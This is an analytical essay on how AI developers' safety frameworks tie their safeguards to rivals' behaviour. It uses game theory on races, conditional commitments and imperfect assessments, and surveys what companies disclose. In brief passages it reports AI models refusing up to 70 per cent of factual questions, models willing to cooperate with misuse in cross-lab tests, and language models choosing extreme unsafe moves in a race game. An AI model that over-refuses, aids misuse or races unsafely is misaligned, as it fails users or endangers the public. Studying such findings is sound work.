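OpenAI gives two reasons for the clause. A careless rival could significantly raise the risk to the world, and it would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. If anyone can get help with a weapon elsewhere, OpenAI's filters inconvenience legitimate users and protect few people. OpenAI also anticipated Tegmark's objection. It promises to stay more protective than the rival, and presents this promise as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

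On paper, that promise prevents the worst kind of race. If every developer followed OpenAI's clause accurately, the clause alone could not push any of them below the least careful company. But all of them could still drop to just above that company's level, which could be very low. A developer that requires its safeguards to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests could lower that to 11 per cent if a rival blocked only 10 per cent, and still be the more protective of the two. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but of the clause's conditions, it depends most on OpenAI's own judgment.

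Tegmark's statement is about where the whole industry is heading, and the clause is only a small part of the evidence for it. Marcus is right that the clause makes OpenAI's requirements negotiable. But a company under competitive pressure can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a clause that requires proof and a public announcement is more restrictive than the option to rewrite. The clause may do its main harm before OpenAI uses it, since rivals have less reason to maintain their standards if they read it as a sign that OpenAI expects standards to fall.

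### Has OpenAI used the clause, and did it survive?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause as of early December 2026. Using it properly would have required a public acknowledgement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it. Rivals' models can count in the ordinary assessments without any announcement, so the absence of one doesn't show whether they have influenced those.

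In 2026 OpenAI mostly tightened its safeguards, and in August it paused some training. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime". This is nearly the opposite of the clause's reasoning. But Altman was describing a temporary approach, and he did not promise what OpenAI would do if a rival released something dangerous.

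OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it did so because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability. These reasons concern OpenAI's own models rather than its rivals' safeguards.

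The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by early December, so it is too early to say whether the clause survived. The clause formally stands until OpenAI replaces the April 2025 text, and OpenAI has continued to use that framework's levels. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability and linked to the 2025 framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave another model the same rating on 5 November and released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

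OpenAI's later statements suggest what might replace the framework, but they don't settle what will happen to the clause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from research to release.

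On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with no exception for a company with a careless rival. If OpenAI adopted that principle as its own rule, the clause tying its safeguards to its rivals would be hard to keep. But it proposed the principle as a standard for all developers, so that the more cautious ones would not be at a disadvantage. A company can support a common standard and still want an exception until that standard exists.

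### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This went further than any of Anthropic's current promises. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If the runner-up dropped out, the leader could slow down without losing its lead.

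OpenAI gave no method for judging whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously or was likely to succeed soon. Its suggested trigger requires a two-year forecast about technology that the rival develops largely in secret. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, so nobody could know in advance what assistance would involve.

A company could also avoid the promise without breaking it, by concluding that the leading rival was not careful enough. If several companies were about equally close, the Charter offered no way to decide which should continue.

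OpenAI appears never to have acted on the promise, which is missing from the principles it published in April 2026. In its November statement, OpenAI favoured an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed over a race that one company wins. The Charter addressed the same problem by having the other companies help one careful developer finish. OpenAI now wants all of them to continue under shared standards, which work only if each company can tell that the others are following them.

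### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's condition is the broadest and the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some protections do society much less good unless every developer of powerful AI systems adopts them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It set no standard of evidence or minimum level of protection, and it did not commit to announcing a change. This condition could apply to the entire framework, whereas OpenAI's clause permits an adjustment in one capability area under four conditions.

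Microsoft's and Meta's February 2025 frameworks have no comparable clause, but a rival's release can affect how dangerous the companies judge their own models to be. Microsoft considers how much help a model provides beyond the tools already available, including models whose weights are public. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, Meta's model would no longer meet that description if a rival released one that gave attackers the same help. Either company could therefore require fewer safeguards for the same model after a careless rival's release, without changing its policy or announcing anything.

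OpenAI largely avoids this problem by measuring capabilities against fixed baselines. Its High thresholds compare a model with the tools available in 2021 for biology, and with the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024 for self-improvement. A rival's new release cannot change either baseline. OpenAI takes rivals into account later, when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

xAI's main thresholds do not depend on rivals at all. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company set fixed scores for its own models: they should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A threshold of this kind can be too lenient, as the one for honesty arguably is, but a rival's behavior cannot make it more so.

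These are all 2025 texts, and the four companies may have changed their wording since.

### When may a developer compare models under the EU Code?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also allows comparisons with other models, but on very different terms. A developer may do less assessment work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it may not need an independent outside evaluation, but it still has to keep the risk acceptable.

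The reference model must be safe. It must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also have enough information about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. It can then claim that its new model is similar only if it foresees no materially different danger, the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, and no known difference between the two would increase the risk.

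A developer already has enough information about its own earlier models but will rarely have enough about a rival's, so companies can use this provision mostly to compare new models with their own old ones. They can't use it to compare a new model with a rival's if the rival's model is dangerous or the rival discloses too little about it. By contrast, a developer making a marginal risk argument points to a dangerous model to justify its own.

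The Code may also limit what OpenAI could do under its clause. OpenAI's second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under the Code and California law. It states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. This rule has no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI could still take rivals into account when deciding what is acceptable, because it lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments.

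### The clauses compared

| Clause | Direction | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Action | Disclosure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: lead | Delay | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | "Clear" | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: matching | Up | Every close rival can contain catastrophic risk | "Strong" | Match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying if necessary | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic |
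| Anthropic: upleveling | Up | One rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | "Strong" | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: marginal-risk procedure | Permits going ahead | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk | What it knows about rivals | Explain the comparison and its effect on the decision | Risk Report, with possible redactions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
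| OpenAI: adjustment clause | Down | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" | May lower requirements in that area, but must stay more protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement and information to validate the comparison | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI: baseline risk | Either | Rivals' deployed models have crossed the thresholds | Review of deployments and public evidence of safeguards | Count the existing risk when judging its own safeguards | No separate notice | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
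| OpenAI: Charter (2018) | Stop competing | A careful, value-aligned project is close to artificial general intelligence | None stated; suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance within two years | Assist the project | None stated | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Down, by implication | Others do not adopt similar protocols | None stated | May not adopt its own protocols | None stated | Google DeepMind |
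| Microsoft (February 2025) | Down, through its risk assessment | Available tools already provide similar help | Assessment of additional help | May judge its model less dangerous | No separate notice | Microsoft |
| Meta (February 2025) | Down, through its threshold | Its model does not "uniquely" enable an attack | Assessment against its attack scenarios | May place its model in a lower risk category | No separate notice | Meta |
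| xAI (August 2025) | None in its main thresholds | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Less assessment | A new model is at least as safe as a safe reference model | Enough information about both models, and no known difference that raises risk | May skip some assessment work | Justification to the EU's AI Office | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |

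## When does matching rivals raise safety, and how clearly must rivals be seen?

The clauses compared above all make a developer's safeguards depend on its judgement of its rivals. A hypothetical example shows when this can make anyone safer. Two developers each choose care or haste without knowing what the other will choose. Each number measures how good an outcome is for a developer, counting everything it values, including profit and avoiding a catastrophe.

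| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| The developer is hasty | 3 | 2 |

A careful developer with a hasty rival does worst, because it falls behind and still has to live with the danger its rival creates.

### Care pays only if the rival is probably careful

If both developers are careful, each gets 4, and one that switched to being hasty would get 3. If both are hasty, each gets 2, and one that switched to being careful would get 0. Both outcomes are stable because neither developer would gain by changing alone, although both prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

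Which outcome the two developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Care is then worth 4p on average, and haste is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Care is at least as good as haste when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A developer that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of being careful would choose haste, because haste is worth 2.6 and care is worth 2.4. If the rival has the same doubts, both hurry, although both would have been careful if they had been slightly more confident in each other.

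Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, made the same comparison in general terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate: more trust that the other company will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, and a worse outcome when neither cooperates.

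Trust is p in the example, and the other four are the numbers in the table. Changing any one of those numbers by one point in the helpful direction (4 to 5, 0 to 1, 3 to 2, or 2 to 1) lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Liability for accidents could make haste less rewarding, and customers who pay more for safe products could make care more rewarding. A developer that thought its rival had an even chance of being careful would then do no worse by being careful itself, even if it learned nothing more about the rival. Better information about rivals is only one way to make care worthwhile, and it may not always be the cheapest.

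Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are nearly tied, because each has more to gain by exploiting the other's caution. A large enough gain changes the nature of the problem.

### If haste always pays, trust is not enough

Suppose a hasty developer with a careful rival gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Haste is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever the value of p. Both developers choose haste and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about the rival can't solve it alone, because even a developer that is certain its rival is careful gets 5 by hurrying and only 4 by being careful.

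A matching pledge can help by making haste less rewarding. Suppose one developer promises to be careful for as long as its rival is, and the rival believes the promise. If the developer can see haste and respond before the rival has secured its gain, the rival can no longer get 5 by hurrying alone. It gets 4 if it is careful and 2 if it hurries, because the developer then hurries too, so it does better by being careful.

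A rival's response deters haste only if it comes soon enough. Suppose the developers receive these payoffs every month. A developer that turns hasty gains 1 a month (5 instead of 4) until its rival responds, and then loses 2 a month (2 instead of 4). With a year left in the race, it comes out ahead only if the rival takes more than eight months to respond. With three months left, a delay of more than two months is enough. Inspectors who needed ten weeks to find a breach would therefore deter haste early in the race but not near the end, when the models are probably most dangerous. A developer that expects its rival to turn hasty near the end also has less reason to hold back before then.

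Askell and colleagues argue that companies which deal with each other repeatedly find cooperation easier, because they can build trust early and would face retaliation if they broke it. But they add that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round, in which nobody has time to retaliate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which research by any developer can cause a disaster for all of them. Rivals can observe a developer's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. The model also assumes that those capabilities bring profit and risk only after the lag, so it probably understates the danger of secrecy. In practice, a developer can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, and such a system can do harm before its release.

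Some prisoner's dilemmas in this literature aren't good evidence that AI developers are in one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to two competing economies, where each one's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so both sides cut it to the lowest viable level. But each side would cut alignment work even if it had no opponent, because safety doesn't appear in the formula. The calculation shows what would happen if governments valued only capability, but it doesn't establish that they do.

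Experiments suggest that people in such races respond to each other. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, as a matching pledge requires. Those who were behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a matching pledge will be least reliable from a company that is behind. However, the participants were not running companies and had much less at stake.

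Leading language models played a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where both players commit to a move before either sees the other's. An unsafe move takes a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. It also has a higher payoff in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent plays safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if not. The models showed "extreme policies", in the words of the paper's full title, while humans were more diverse. The only downside of unsafe play is a risk that builds up for the unsafe player alone, so the game is a poor guide to catastrophes, which also harm the careful player.

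### What if both developers promise to match?

A promise to match works well when one developer makes it and the other responds. If both promise "I will if you will", both can keep their word while neither acts. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) points out that some pairs of conditional promises are impossible to keep together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

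Their solution is to make each promise depend on the other player's promise instead of the other player's action. In one of their examples, a divorcing husband and wife each choose a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Neither spouse can do worse by hiring a flexible lawyer instead of a tough one, and if both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate.

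The two developers could do the same if each promised to be careful provided that the other had made an identical promise, and to be hasty otherwise. If both make this promise, the only possible outcome is that both are careful.

Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result for two-player games with a finite number of options. If the players can choose from a rich enough set of voluntary promises, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could get if the other did its worst. Neither player would then gain by changing only its own promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer can always get at least 2 by being hasty, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both are careful and each gets 4.

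The theorem also covers many worse outcomes, including the race in which both developers get 2. In another outcome, one developer is always careful and the other is hasty half the time. The careful developer would get 2 on average, no more than in an open race, while the other would get 4.5. The theorem shows that conditional promises can sustain care, but the developers would still have to agree on which promises to make. Kalai and colleagues suggest that players can often do this by talking first and then signing the same contract.

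The theorem assumes that each promise responds to the other with perfect accuracy and is carried out exactly as designed. Kalai and colleagues describe these commitments as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open what players could achieve if commitments were only partly observable. Some earlier researchers argued that secret instructions to an agent could not really change the outcome of a game, while others argued that they could change it drastically.

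AI companies' promises are only partially observable. OpenAI can read Anthropic's policy but cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic will follow it. Making a pledge depend on a rival's pledge removes the circularity, but each company still needs a way to tell whether the other keeps its word.

Conditional promises can also help companies share evidence. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players with private information. It gives examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome if they can reveal their information conditionally, but not if they can only reveal it unconditionally. Similarly, a developer that would never publish its security details might show them to a rival's assessor in return for the same access to the rival's details.

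Shops' promises to match any competitor's price show that a matching pledge can be powerful without benefiting the public. A shop gains few customers by cutting its price if the others follow at once. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that such promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. Developers that match each other's safeguards would likewise gain little by cutting them. But a pledge to match each other on something the public wants them to compete over, such as price, would discourage that competition just as much.

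### How good does a report on a rival have to be?

In the first version of the example, where a hasty developer gets only 3 against a careful rival, a developer needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival is careful. Suppose it starts with even odds, and an assessor then passes or fails the rival. The assessor passes 90 per cent of careful developers. Whether a pass makes the developer sure enough depends on what share of hasty developers the assessor also passes.

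If the assessor reviews 100 careful developers and 100 hasty ones, and passes 90 of the careful ones and 60 of the hasty ones, then 90 of the 150 that pass are careful. A developer that passes therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being careful, which is too low. If the assessor passes only 30 of the hasty ones, 90 of the 120 that pass are careful, and the chance rises to 75 per cent, which is enough. The dividing line is 45 hasty developers passing, which gives a chance of two-thirds.

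An assessor can thus recognise nearly every careful company and still not help rivals decide, because it also passes many careless ones. A safety document that almost any company would be willing to publish does not help them either. Evidence can change a rival's mind only if a hasty developer would find it difficult to produce.

More suspicious developers need better evidence. If a developer thinks its rival has only a one-in-three chance of being careful, a pass from the stricter assessor raises that chance to just 60 per cent. For a pass to convince this developer, the assessor could pass at most 22.5 per cent of hasty developers.

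Several weak reports can make up for the lack of a strong one. If a developer starts with even odds that a rival is careful, and two of the more lenient assessors both pass the rival, the developer can be 69 per cent sure that the rival is careful, provided the assessors' mistakes are independent. If both assessors rely on the same documents from the rival, the second report may add almost nothing.

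Small doubts about each rival add up as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and care is worth 4 if all of them are careful but 0 if even one is hasty. If each rival is independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. This is just below the 2/3 needed for care to be the better choice, so the developer would choose haste even though it is quite sure about each rival. Anthropic's matching clause has the same weakness.

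The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the four rivals act independently. If the same market pressures or laws tend to make them all careful or all hasty, the chance that all are careful could be nearer to 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one hasty rival is as bad as four, which is right only for some dangers. This assumption fits AI help with weapons better than it fits dangers that grow with the number of careless companies.

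Each developer also needs evidence about the other. A rival will be careful only if it is sufficiently confident that the developer is careful, so a developer with excellent evidence about its rival must still consider what evidence the rival has about it. If only one company submits to inspection, it shows that it is careful but doesn't learn whether its rival is too.

### What happens when a careful company fails the test?

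In the prisoner's dilemma version, each developer is careful because it expects its rivals to respond if it rushes. Even a good assessor will sometimes wrongly fail a careful company, and that company's rivals then have to decide whether to respond.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels, groups of companies that restrict production to keep prices high. Each member knows its own output and the market price but not the others' output. A low price may mean that a member cheated by producing too much, or just that demand was weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, for a fixed period they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, then restrict output again.

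In this model nobody ever cheats, and every member knows that. Green and Porter showed that it is still rational for members to carry out the punishment whenever the price falls too far. If they ignored low prices because they trusted each other, cheating would become profitable and their trust would no longer be justified.

The same happens to the two developers. Suppose an assessor examines both in every round and publishes the results, and that both turn hasty for a few rounds if either fails. The assessor passes 90 per cent of careful companies, so in any round when both are careful, there is a 19 per cent chance that it wrongly fails at least one of them (1 − 0.9²). If the developers value later rounds as much as the present one, two rounds of haste are enough to make cheating unprofitable when the assessor passes 30 per cent of hasty companies, and three are needed when it passes 60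 per cent.

The developers would then spend about 28 per cent of their time racing under the stricter assessor and about 36 per cent under the more lenient one, even though neither developer had ever cheated. Better evidence makes cheating less attractive, so the punishments can be shorter. Reducing how often careful companies fail the assessment would help more directly, because these mistaken failures cause all of the racing.

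When a cartel punishes cheating with a price war, its customers at least pay less, but AI developers that punish a violation by rushing put the public in danger. This seems to be a strong reason to enforce a safety agreement in another way, such as by fining the offender or excluding it from shared research. The members of Green and Porter's cartel could not use such penalties because they could not punish one company without punishing all of them.

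Green and Porter also assumed that the industry is stable, that companies decide only how much to produce, that everyone knows everyone else's costs, and that they all see the same signal. These assumptions fit AI developers badly. Their industry can change within months, and each company has a private, incomplete impression of what the others are doing, so two developers might disagree about whether a punishment was under way.

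Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes each company understands the other's actions perfectly. In practice, they note, it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement, and a company might underinvest in safety by accident. They see value in some forgiveness because it can keep a misunderstanding from starting a spiral of distrust. But too much forgiveness would let a company cheat without consequences by calling it a misunderstanding.

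### How copying a rival can lower everyone's safeguards

Because real safeguards come in degrees, companies that match each other can also lower them gradually through small errors in what they see. Suppose two developers both start with safeguards at a level of 100. They take turns matching the level they see in the other, but each underestimates it by 10 per cent. The first developer sees 90 and lowers its safeguards to 90. The second then sees 81 and lowers its own to that level. The next three steps bring the level to 73, 66 and 59, about two-fifths below where it started, although each developer only tried to match the other.

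Such underestimates are plausible because rivals may not count safeguards that a company doesn't disclose. Random mistakes do much less harm, since an underestimate of 10 per cent followed by an overestimate of 10 per cent leaves the safety level at 99 per cent of where it started.

A "meet or exceed" rule prevents the decline if it also forbids a company from lowering its own level. The first developer, already at 100, would see 90 and change nothing. In Anthropic's matching clause, "meet or exceed" refers to its rivals' level. A company well above its rivals could lower its safeguards to their level and still meet it, so the clause alone would not prevent the decline.

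OpenAI's downward clause requires it to stay more protective than the careless rival, but safeguards could still fall. Suppose two developers both used such a clause to the full, each underestimating the other's safeguards by 10 per cent and setting its own 1 per cent above that estimate. Safeguards that started at 100 would fall to about 62 in five steps. To cancel out the error, each developer would have to stay about 11 per cent above its estimate.

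A rule that never lets safeguards fall can make mistakes hard to reverse. If a developer even occasionally overestimates its rival's safeguards, it raises its own and can't lower them, and the rival may then have to follow. Both could end up with expensive measures that neither would have chosen, and be tempted to abandon the rule. They also couldn't drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless unless they could show that a replacement was at least as good.

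A fixed floor stops this decline. If neither developer may go below 80, the levels fall from 100 to 90, 81 and then 80, and stay there however badly the developers misjudge each other. Anthropic's plan not to weaken its protections against chemical and biological weapons works as such a floor, though it is only a plan. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues suggest that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces together raise the floor to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

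A floor helps only if it is high enough. A floor of 50 would not have affected any of the five steps above. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns in its title that a weak floor may even do harm. It models minimum safety levels for the developer of a general-purpose system and for the specialists who later adapt it. These companies work on the same product in turn, so the result may not hold for rivals. Still, anyone proposing a low floor as a harmless first step should consider how companies will respond to it.

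### Seeing capability is not the same as seeing safety

So far the two developers have been trying to find out how careful their rival is, but much of the formal research on AI races examines what happens when developers learn how capable their rivals are. Some of it suggests that they would be better off without that information.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The model also includes the teams' "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's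 success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. According to the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know both. (It is zero if they don't even know their own, but developers can hardly arrange that.)

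A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong.

Public information about capabilities can also lower the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

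In their model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled a race between two states and used a number, decisiveness, for how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives the leader a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20.

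Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. The incentive to cut safety is the larger effect in highly decisive races, but relaxing is the larger effect when luck matters more. In the case they simulated, with high enmity, public information became riskier once decisiveness rose above about 6.

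They also found that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in safety. This assumption probably fits AI better than the simpler model, since several companies run powerful AI systems at once and any of them could have an accident.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can go wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of the satellite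 Sputnik, also in 1957, to illustrate the opposite danger, because it made the positions of two close rivals public and started the space race. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure.

This does not imply that knowing how careful a rival is would be dangerous, because in both models information about a rival means information about its capability. A team infers its rival's likely level of care from the rival's incentives. It never observes the rival's safety level and then adjusts its own, so it cannot make or keep a pledge to match it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges a related limitation. Both players in its main model learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, so neither has a better safety practice that the other could adopt.

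The perplexity figures that OpenAI decided to publish reveal capability but not safeguards. If the leading US companies are just a few months apart, and a small lead is worth a great deal, these models suggest that such figures could make the race more dangerous. But the figures could also reassure a company that had overestimated OpenAI, as the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet Union. Publishing evidence about safeguards alongside the figures would at least give a close rival some reason to be careful.

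Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future research the case where rivals can make agreements and base their behavior on each other's. They expect that information would play a different role there and could sometimes make everyone better off.

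## What can a developer see of its rivals' safety today?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Its main rivals do publish safety frameworks and long reports on their new models, and Anthropic also assesses its overall risk every few months. But most of the evidence about each company's safety comes from the company itself.

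| Source | What a rival can learn from it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which dangers a developer tests for and what it intends to do about them | The developer |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The risk from all its models together | Anthropic; METR has reviewed the part on automated research |
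| Anthropic's safety roadmap | Its safety goals and which ones it has met | Anthropic |
| Tests of a rival's public model | What the model can do and how easily people can misuse it | Whoever runs the tests |
| Government institutes' reports | Capabilities, and sometimes safeguards, before release | The institute, with access from the developer |
| Outside ratings | How companies compare on what they disclose | The rater, relying largely on companies' own documents |

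### What companies publish about themselves

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and which safeguards it applied. The developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out. Anthropic's Risk Reports have the same weakness, though they cover much more. Mowshowitz found that almost all of the 186-page August report was new, and that some of it was alarming material Anthropic had no duty to disclose. The report moderately improved his view of the company, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, and a rival has to assume the same.

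METR could check part of that assumption because Anthropic showed it a private version of the report. In one sentence of the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

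The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's duties to delay can begin at roughly a factor of 2, and a rival could not have learned from that sentence how close the company was to that level. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

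METR had similar trouble with the first Risk Report, from February. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could also draw on an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and details of a staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report, whereas a rival had only that public version.

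Anthropic's roadmap gives rivals still less to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects, and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders know that Anthropic says it finished the report, but they can't judge whether the report is any good.

### What outside tests and ratings add

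A developer can buy access to a rival's public model and test it, so it doesn't have to rely only on the rival's own reports. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models for misaligned behavior with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made few errors but were often unhelpful.

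This is good evidence of how the models behaved, but it covers only part of each company's overall precautions, which Anthropic's matching clause compares. Anthropic could not learn from o3's answers how well OpenAI protected the model's weights, or whether anyone was monitoring OpenAI's internal agents.

Government institutes can see a model earlier than rivals can. The British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024 and published joint reports on both. The institutes had no commercial stake in the results, but the developers had volunteered the models, and there would be no such report on a rival that didn't.

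The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. The graders used public material and an optional questionnaire, so a secretive company may get a bad grade even if its precautions are good. That may be a fair way to encourage disclosure, but OpenAI's downward clause requires confirmation that a rival is careless, which a low grade alone cannot provide.

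### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers send other information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and normally send a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The public cannot obtain these submissions through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

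New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies send the AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model that the safety chapter covers. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

A regulator may therefore know that a rival is careful, or that it had a serious accident last month, while the companies whose pledges depend on that rival do not. Companies will report more candidly if their competitors cannot read the reports, but this confidentiality limits how much these laws can help with pledges that depend on competitors.

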